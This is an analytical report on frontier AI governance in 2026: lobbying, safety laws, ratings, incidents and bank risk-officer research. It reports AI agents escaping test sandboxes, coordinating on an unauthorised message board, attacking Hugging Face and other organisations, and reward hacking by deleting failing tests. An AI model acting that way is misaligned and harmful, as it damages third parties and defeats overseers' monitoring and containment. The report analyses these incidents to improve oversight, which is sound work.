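The change could mean that OpenAI's technical evidence had finally reached its lobbyists. The September statement came eight days after the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and less than two months after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. But the reasons could also be political, since Congress was deadlocked, states were passing laws anyway, and voters were getting angrier about AI. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also noticed the change of tone since 2025, according to Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center* ("Democrats' victory and revolt against data centres"). She objected that Lehane's later proposals still wouldn't oblige companies to share AI's profits with workers.

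The content of OpenAI's proposals gives sceptics some support. A well-resourced developer already does everything on the company's September list, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's blueprint for federal law tied testing, whistleblower and liability provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term, although people who run such tests professionally could have suggested a definition. Under the blueprint, a federal agency would develop the missing tests later, together with the companies it would be testing. Stan reports that OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a political group that wanted a national framework to override state rules, though his donations are not company policy.

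Anthropic's record is more consistent but not spotless. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), while the technology trade groups CTA and Chamber for Progress were lobbying against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. The endorsement came after most of the bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the Senate had already voted for the bill 37 to 0 and that the committee's hearing was three days away. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required fewer changes from it than from a developer without one.

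Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability bill is stronger evidence, because the bill would presumably have protected Anthropic too. However, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Clark of making a clearly false claim that New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies. If the criticism is fair, Clark made a sloppy argument about a bill despite leading a team of careful testers.

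Both companies sometimes supported rules that would burden them, and OpenAI did so more often after its own models had caused trouble. Nothing public shows that a policy employee changed an executive's mind. Published positions are also only part of a company's lobbying. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI developers and advocacy groups were commenting on a Senate safety bill whose text was not yet public. Outsiders can't compare what a company told Senate staff with what it wrote on its blog.

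### A startup with one policy employee, or none

In a small startup, some of these jobs shrink more than others. Somebody still has to write the agent's rules, and it is usually an engineer or founder, who perhaps doesn't think of it as policy. If the startup buys its model, the model comes with its developer's rules on subjects such as pathogens, but the startup has to decide what its own agent may do with a customer's passwords. Research on governing AI probably disappears. A single employee deals with governments, or an outside law firm and a trade coalition do.

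An outside lawyer can explain a law but knows only what the startup tells them about the agent. If the agent deletes part of a customer's database and an engineer restores it within an hour, the engineer may see it as an ordinary bug and never ask the lawyer whether the startup has to report it. Regular advice is also expensive. Four hours a week at $1,000 an hour would cost $208,000 a year, about the bottom of OpenAI's pay range for a model policy manager.

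A coalition gives a startup access to lawmakers that it couldn't get alone. But the coalition's positions are compromises, and members with large policy departments have more time to draft them. Imbue, which has one policy employee, belongs to the Agentic Futures Initiative alongside Anthropic, which has a whole policy department. A startup may also belong to a trade group that opposes a bill the startup likes. Unless the startup sends its own letter, as Imbue did for SB 1047, legislators will reasonably assume that it agrees with the group.

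Large developers also speak for startups. OpenAI asked California in 2025 and Congress in 2026 to exempt small developers from rules meant for large ones. The Next Web warns that smaller firms would have to build a whole department to comply with OpenAI's proposed rules. An exemption would solve that problem only until a startup outgrew it, and someone at the startup would have to track whether it still qualified.

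If one employee both advises the founders on risk and speaks to officials, the startup can at least put someone else in charge of the evidence. An engineer would keep the test results and send them to the founders and an independent director before the policy employee used them. The employee would then need a written result to support any public claim about the agent's safety, and the director would also see the results the employee left out.

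## Which laws and codes require named safety responsibilities

None of the three American state laws on the most powerful AI models requires a developer to appoint a safety officer. A European code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it agree to make particular executives and directors responsible for risk. All four apply only to companies that train very large models, so they leave out most startups that build agents.

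The first threshold is the number of operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) used to train a model. The state laws also have a revenue threshold, and developers above it have many more duties.

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires inside the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | More than 10²⁵ operations | Set responsibilities for directors and executives, with resources to match | Voluntary, but the law behind it has applied since August 2025 |
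| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, internal governance, whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Published safety framework, internal governance, three named contacts | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | All of the above, plus an annual independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |

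Imbue's 2023 cluster had about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster would pass the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers can meet those duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* or in some other way. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

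The code's eighth commitment covers internal organisation. The Commission presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it does four things:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives in charge of risky work, such as the head of research, manage the risks it creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this and conducts risk assessments. That executive must not also run research or product development.
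- An internal auditor or someone similar checks the whole system for the board, with outside help where appropriate.

This is essentially the three lines model with a board committee above it. The monitoring executive cannot also run research, which in effect makes the safety function independent. OpenAI has signed the code, so Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, probably could not be that executive. OpenAI may have given the job to someone else or meet the commitment in another way.

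The code's requirements are lighter for smaller companies. One director can replace the board committee, and the board can review the company's risk management periodically instead of appointing an auditor. A small company still needs an executive to monitor risk, but the code doesn't repeat the ban on that person running research, so the chief scientist of a small neolab could apparently do both.

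Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, though what counts as enough is open to dispute. Finally, signatories commit to a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of such a culture but doesn't make them separate requirements. They include anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

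Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's duties on 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law requires developers above the revenue threshold to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively itself. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed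 out that the law sets no standard for that governance. A company could therefore describe anything from a powerful safety officer to a committee that rarely meets.

The company must then follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). This makes voluntary stopping procedures legally binding. If the framework requires a safety committee to review every release, skipping a review could break the law. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less in its framework.

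SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which mostly means safety staff. These employees can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If a fired employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

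That list of recipients does not include outside safety organisations such as METR, so these rules would probably not protect the kind of contact for which Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act defined a large developer by computing power. The amendment uses revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This change brings the act closer to California's law.

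Large developers must give New York the names of three contacts, the first of whom handles the state's inquiries. Of the four rules, this one most literally requires developers to name someone, but a contact could be a lawyer with no say over the models. The amendment bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

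All three states define such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so agents breaking into another company, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would not be enough to qualify. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit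 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework, which could reveal a safety lead who has a title but no power. This requirement may be the most useful part of the three state laws for outsiders trying to judge a safety team. But the audit mainly covers compliance, as does the outside review that Anthropic commissions.

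The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws form a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues call the laws a patchwork. "National standard" is the more accurate description of the rules on internal organisation, except for the Illinois audit requirement.

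### Which duties apply to three invented companies

The first company is a startup with 30 employees that builds agents on a model it bought. The second is a neolab with 60 employees, $2 billion from investors and no revenue. It has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and is about to let outsiders try it for free. The third has trained a similar model and earned $800 million last year. All three operate in the three states and the EU, and the two that train models have signed the European code.

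| Duty | Agent startup | Neolab | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set responsibilities for directors and executives (EU) | No | Yes, probably the lighter version | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection for safety staff (California, and Illinois from 2027) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basic public report when releasing a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework (state laws) | No | No | Yes |
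| Anonymous internal reporting channel (California, and Illinois from 2027) | No | No | Yes |
| Three named contacts (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | No | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No | No | Yes |

The agent startup has none of these duties, and it would remain exempt even with $800 million in revenue as long as it only bought models. Its exemption would be less clear if it downloaded an open model and trained it further, because the states count the original training as well as later changes. Its safety employee has only ordinary whistleblower protection, which in California covers reports of lawbreaking. That may not cover a report that an agent deleted customers' files, because the deletion may not be illegal.

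The neolab's state duties begin when it starts training, except for the public report, which is due when it gives outsiders access. From January, it will need someone who can decide within 72 hours, even over a weekend, whether an incident must be reported. But the fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. If the neolab ignored those duties, an attorney general would have few ways to punish it under the three laws, though a safety employee could still sue over retaliation in California.

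A large developer has every duty in the table. It must also send the states a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This matters for agents that work on the company's own code. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so one that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a neolab controlled by a big technology company could count as large without selling anything.

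### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, none of which is a neolab. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

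The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026) reports that it is legally unenforceable. A company that skips the accord's audit risks embarrassment. Illinois can fine a company that skips the state's audit up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Signing the accord is unlikely to excuse a company from the Illinois law. Illinois lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires equivalent audits, and the accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require them.

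### What startups need from their model suppliers

A startup that buys its model has no duties under these rules, but it still has to decide whether its agent is safe. To decide, it needs evidence from the model's supplier, ideally a component safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe for a stated use.

For example, a supplier might argue that its model won't sabotage the code it writes, as long as the model can't read customers' passwords and a person reviews every change. The startup would then have to show that its product meets both conditions. If the startup later dropped the human review to save time, its engineers would know that the supplier's argument no longer applied to their product.

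Barrett and colleagues reported in August 2026 that developers do not currently provide component safety cases. They reached this conclusion while working through the fictional robotics company's decision, not by surveying developers. They chose that scenario partly because Google DeepMind had already published what they call a potential component safety case on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people who oversee it. So at least one developer has produced something close to what customers need.

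The documents that the laws require leave out much of what a startup needs to know about a model. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but startups also need to know how often a model makes ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong folder. The European code requires a more detailed report on each model, but only regulators receive the full version, and the public gets a summary at most.

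Suppliers have understandable reasons not to give a written assurance. It might expose them to lawsuits, and the argument behind it would need checking whenever the model changed. A startup could ask for less, such as test results on its own kind of task, advance notice of changes and someone to call about an incident. A startup with 30 employees has little bargaining power alone, so startups would probably do better to ask together.

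### Whether small companies should be exempt

The main argument for exempting small companies is cost. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". At the 30-person startup, one full-time compliance employee would be more than 3% of the workforce, and might do less for safety than an engineer who tested the agent. Strict rules can also protect large companies from new competitors, an argument Imbue made against licensing, although it supported SB 1047.

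Some founders supported SB 53 anyway. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Darius Emrani, whose company Scorecard runs a platform for agent builders. He argued that transparency had made self-driving cars safer and could do the same for agents. The senator's office chose supporters to quote, and founders who don't train huge models could support the law without taking on much of a burden themselves.

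The case against the exemption is that a developer's revenue does not determine how dangerous its agents are. An agent that can break into servers is just as dangerous if its developer has no customers, and outsiders will have had fewer chances to find its faults. California's legislators accepted part of this argument, writing that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need new laws. They raised the threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, rather than deriving the new figure from an estimate of danger.

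Revenue is also a poor measure of what a neolab can afford. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, training a model up to the 10²⁶ threshold on Imbue's old cluster would cost about $139 million. A safety executive paid $500,000 a year would add less than half a percent to that. Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell, but it could presumably afford an audit too. It is not publicly known whether it has passed the threshold.

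The exemption therefore makes sense for the agent startup but is hard to justify for the neolab. Computing power is a better guide than revenue, but an imperfect one because companies such as Flapping Airplanes are trying to train capable models with much less of it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions so that "large" covers "well-resourced" developers. Counting investment raised as well as revenue would serve that aim, because it would include the best-funded neolabs and still exempt a 30-person company that buys its model.

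## What ratings and incidents show about safety outcomes at AI developers

Two recent studies together rate the safety procedures of 16 AI developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest ratings in both. In the summer of 2026, the same two companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. This evidence doesn't show whether good procedures prevent harm, because the ratings mostly measure what companies write down, and the incidents are too few and too unevenly reported to compare different kinds of company.

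### What the ratings measure

Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. They worked from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades exclude anything that came to light later. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades.

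Five of the indicators clearly concern how a company is organised. One covers its legal structure, one covers who owns and oversees risk, and three cover the treatment of whistleblowers. Alongside the grades, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

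*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined only the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice missing from the framework scores 0%, a partly described one 25%, and an exemplary one 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The median company scored 18%.

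Governance makes up a quarter of that score, and its criteria resemble the three lines model. Anthropic scored 75% on one criterion for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI scored 90% on another for its Safety Advisory Group. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. A company that matched the best provision among its peers on each criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with the current median of 20%.

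The table shows the nine companies in the AI Safety Index and the two startups that Stelling and colleagues rated. It omits five larger companies that appear only in Stelling and colleagues' study.

| Developer | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, governance | Framework, overall | Framework, governance |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | 12% |
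| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| Z.ai | D- | F | No framework | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No framework | No framework |
| xAI | F | F | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework | No framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No framework | No framework |
| Magic | Not rated | Not rated | 11% | 10% |
| Cohere | Not rated | Not rated | 8% | 7% |

Few startups appear in either study. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard. This criterion excludes companies with no released model, such as Safe Superintelligence, and companies that build agents on models bought from others, such as Imbue.

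Magic and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, both came near the bottom of the framework ratings. Magic scored low even though its policy has a numerical threshold for alerting the board, which few companies have. A low score may partly reflect a policy's length, since a short one is bound to omit many of the 65 practices. But Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management.

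The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products by Staufer and colleagues, includes more startups, among them Perplexity, Manus and Moonshot AI. Its categories mostly describe the product, such as how independently the agent works, so it reveals little about the developer's staff. According to its website, 25 agents have no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no sign of testing by outsiders. Only four have their own system card. The first edition of the survey, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about safety.

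The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. The survey doesn't quite support that description, because a startup that never tested its agent would have no test results to withhold. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

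### Why a high score is not evidence of less harm

Only one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index directly records serious harm that a company's products have caused or allegedly caused, and the institute added it this year. The same area of the index includes four sets of standard safety tests, which measure how a model answers in a laboratory. The institute acknowledges that relying on these tests probably understates real harm.

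Using the index as evidence that safety teams work would also be circular, because having a team can itself raise a company's grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, but reviewers raised their framework grades slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

Both ratings reward openness. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in the index. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies are probably more willing to answer, and answering probably also improves a company's grade, since taking part is itself an indicator. Mistral, which did not answer and came last, objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted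 Mistral "many, many times".

Companies also depart from their own documents. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the company was enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of it. A company's practices can also be better than its documents suggest, and a startup with excellent testers but no time to write would score close to zero.

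The two ratings agree on the leaders, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers did its grading, but its indicators for safety frameworks and the underlying evidence came from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the framework ratings. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the company narrowed its commitment to pause. The AI Safety Index does cover the narrower policy, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+. An overall grade that averages six areas can therefore stay the same despite a change that matters a great deal to safety staff who want to stop a training run.

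Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring safety outcomes. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, as the coding agent did when it deleted the tests it couldn't pass.

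OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of attempts and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, which fits the ratings. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, although Google DeepMind got a C in the index and xAI an F. Google DeepMind did best on prompt injection. Attackers given up to 15 tries succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

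A company-wide grade therefore doesn't reliably predict how one of the company's models will behave on one kind of fault. The test result is more useful to a startup choosing a model to build on, but it is still a laboratory result, and outsiders should repeat the test. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

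### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune.

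Monitoring failed. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own test, including four days after the victim had disclosed the attack publicly. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

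The dates don't show why OpenAI took so long. If no software was checking the agents' messages, OpenAI needed better monitoring. If an alert reached an employee who didn't know whom to tell, the company needed something monitoring software can't provide, a clear rule for escalation, such as a phone number for someone with the authority to shut the test down.

Because the attack came out of a safety test, it also raises the question of who is responsible for containment. The tester is focused on getting a reliable result and may assume that the infrastructure team has sealed the test network. The infrastructure team may not know that this week's agents are much better at escaping than last month's. For each test, one person should be responsible for containment and be able to refuse to start the test.

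METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than steal the answers. If so, whoever designs the scoring also affects the security risk, and a security engineer should review the design before the agents see it.

Several changes followed, including the pauses described earlier, training without live internet access, a faster off switch and, in November, outside assessors. A little evidence suggests that detection improved. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India (2026). In July, the company was only just working out that its agents were responsible nine days after the attack began. But the September incident was much smaller, OpenAI's staff were already alert, and the restriction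 still failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of reward hacking in December might be another sign of improvement, since attacking a company to understand a scoring system is a related fault. However, Gray Swan measured that rate in 25 scenarios, and the result may be weak evidence of how a thousand agents exchanging messages would behave.

### Anthropic's breaches during security tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

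The breaches involved three models, so the most likely common cause is how Anthropic set up and supervised its tests. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, so the experts who gave Anthropic the highest grade in the AI Safety Index did so without knowing that some of its tests had been misconfigured since April.

Anthropic made its disclosure ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The timing suggests that OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to review its own records. If so, Anthropic found the breaches only because of a competitor's accident, after its routine monitoring had missed them.

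In its 31 August post, Anthropic announced a halt to external cyber evaluations, which suggests that oversight of outside suppliers was part of the problem. In such tests, the outside firm typically builds the practice network and the developer provides the model. Each may assume the other has checked that the network is sealed. The outside firm also may not know how capable an unreleased model is, and the developer may never have inspected the network.

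A contract can close this gap by requiring the tester to show that the network is sealed before receiving the model, and by naming someone at the developer who must approve the setup. A startup that hires a testing firm needs the same terms, but its safety lead is probably the only employee whose job might include reading them.

Both sets of ratings rightly give credit for outside testing. The AI Safety Index's six indicators for risk assessment measure qualities such as how thorough and independent the testing is, but none covers whether anyone can contain the agent during a test. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment in the same summer that its agents escaped from a test. The grade may have been fair, since the experts were not assessing containment.

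Reuters (2026) reported that on 9 September, nine days after the post, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident. This doesn't show that the new precautions failed, because a company may disclose an incident long after it happens, as with the April tests.

### Conclusions the incidents don't support

News that OpenAI would put all its safety teams under a research executive broke on 10 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. The reorganisation probably didn't cause the attack, because a new reporting line can hardly change how staff supervise a test within a day. A connection is still possible, since the memo may have formalised changes that were already under way, and the departure of the head of safety systems may have distracted people. The faster pace of training and releases could also have contributed to both events, because OpenAI gave it as one reason for the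 reorganisation and it leaves less time to check a sandbox.

The two companies' incidents don't show which structure is safer either. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI has an advisory committee, but agents from both companies escaped from security tests. With only two companies, that could easily be a coincidence, or both could have had the same weakness in an area neither structure was designed for.

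A period without another attack would not prove that OpenAI's repairs worked, either. If a company has a 20% chance each year of an attack on this scale and changes nothing after one, it still has about a 91% chance of getting through the next five months without another.

Comparing large developers with startups is harder still, because a large developer runs far more agents. If a large developer ran a million agent tasks in a year and had four serious incidents, a startup running 10,000 equally risky tasks would expect 0.04 incidents and have a 96% chance of having none. Even if the startup's agents were ten times as dangerous, it would still have a 67% chance of having none. No incident at Discovery Loop is public, despite its thousands of improvement loops. At these hypothetical rates, that would be unsurprising whether or not its agents were safe.

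Incidents at smaller companies may also be less likely to become public. Hugging Face was able to detect an intrusion and announce it, but a small victim might never notice one. OpenAI and Anthropic then published accounts of their own failures. The new state laws don't require an agent startup to publish something similar it finds in its logs, and the startup has to worry about how its investors would react.

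### How many companies a fair comparison would need

A researcher could try to avoid these problems by comparing many companies over the same year. Suppose 20% of companies without a safety team have a serious incident in a year, and a safety team halves that to 10%, which would be an excellent result. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

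The number of companies needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to find, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many companies. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 199, so the study needs about 200 companies in each group, or 400 in total.

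There are far too few neolabs for the study to reliably detect the difference. The counts mentioned earlier range from 29 to 119. If half of the 119 had safety teams, the study would have about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. With 29 companies, the chance would be roughly one in nine.

Following the 29 companies for longer would help, but collecting 400 yearly observations would take almost 14 years, and the agents would have changed greatly by then. That estimate also treats each year as an independent case, which is optimistic when the same people run the same company. A very large effect would be easier to detect, but even a fall from 50% to 10% would require about 20 companies in each group.

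A larger sample also can't correct for incidents that stay hidden. Suppose a researcher found 400 companies, and safety teams really halved the risk. Safety teams also find and report more of what goes wrong, so assume that 90% of incidents become public at companies with a team and 30% at companies without one.

| | With a safety team | Without a safety team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies | 200 | 200 |
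| Companies that have an incident | 20 | 40 |
| Share of these incidents that become public | 90% | 30% |
| Publicly known incidents | 18 | 12 |

The public record would show 50% more incidents at the companies with safety teams, even though those companies were twice as safe. Studying 4,000 companies would only make researchers more confident in the same wrong conclusion. To avoid this error, they would need to learn about incidents from sources other than the companies' own staff, such as victims, or auditors who can read the logs at every company in the study.

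## Evidence from other organisations and from experiments

Banks, NASA and large technology companies have employed people to watch for risks longer than agent startups have, and researchers have studied the results. Experimenters have also given teams of AI agents different safety arrangements and measured what the agents did. These studies avoid some of the problems of comparing AI developers, but none of their subjects is much like a startup.

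| Setting | Size | Speed | Measure of loss | Outside safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | Often 30 to 150 people | New versions as often as weekly | No agreed measure | None for most |
| US banks | Up to many thousands of staff | Traders can change a bank's risks within a day | Share prices, profits and bad loans | Several |
| Space shuttle | Thousands of staff and contractors | A few flights a year | Loss of a crew or vehicle | None, since NASA supervised itself |
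| Large technology companies | Thousands of staff | Frequent product launches | No agreed measure | Little regulation of AI at the time |
| Teams of AI agents | Nine agents in the main experiment | One small software project | An exact score | None |

### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer, like a startup's head of safety, tries to limit risks that colleagues have a financial reason to accept. Banks are easier to study because there are hundreds of them and the listed ones have daily share prices.

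Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at 74 large US bank holding companies. The score depended partly on whether the chief risk officer was one of the top executives. Companies that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that did badly in the financial crisis and had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

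The journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in 2013, covers 1995 to 2010. Banks with higher scores went on to have lower tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. They also earned more on their assets, so safety did not obviously cost them money.

In the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences in caution between banks can't explain the result. But a newly cautious chief executive might strengthen the risk department and separately cut the bank's risks at the same time, and the comparison would attribute those cuts to the department.

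*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whom a bank's risk officer reports to. Of the 372 US banks in the data, only 85, mostly large, disclosed enough about reporting lines. Those 85 lost an average of 26% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008.

Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than otherwise similar banks, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Having the risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference.

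These large effects support the case for an independent safety function, but they depend on very few banks. Only seven had an officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse for some unrelated reason, the group's average would have fallen by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that a factor they couldn't measure, related to both the reporting line and the losses, might explain the result.

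Their figures on risk committees are a reason to be wary of arrangements that exist mainly on paper. Having a committee was associated with share returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By this estimate, only committees that met at least seven times a year were associated with higher returns overall, and the average committee met about four times.

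Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reported much less encouraging results in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a study of the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer used the riskiest derivatives substantially more than banks without one (derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan). They did not make more use of older and safer kinds, according to a University of Toronto summary.

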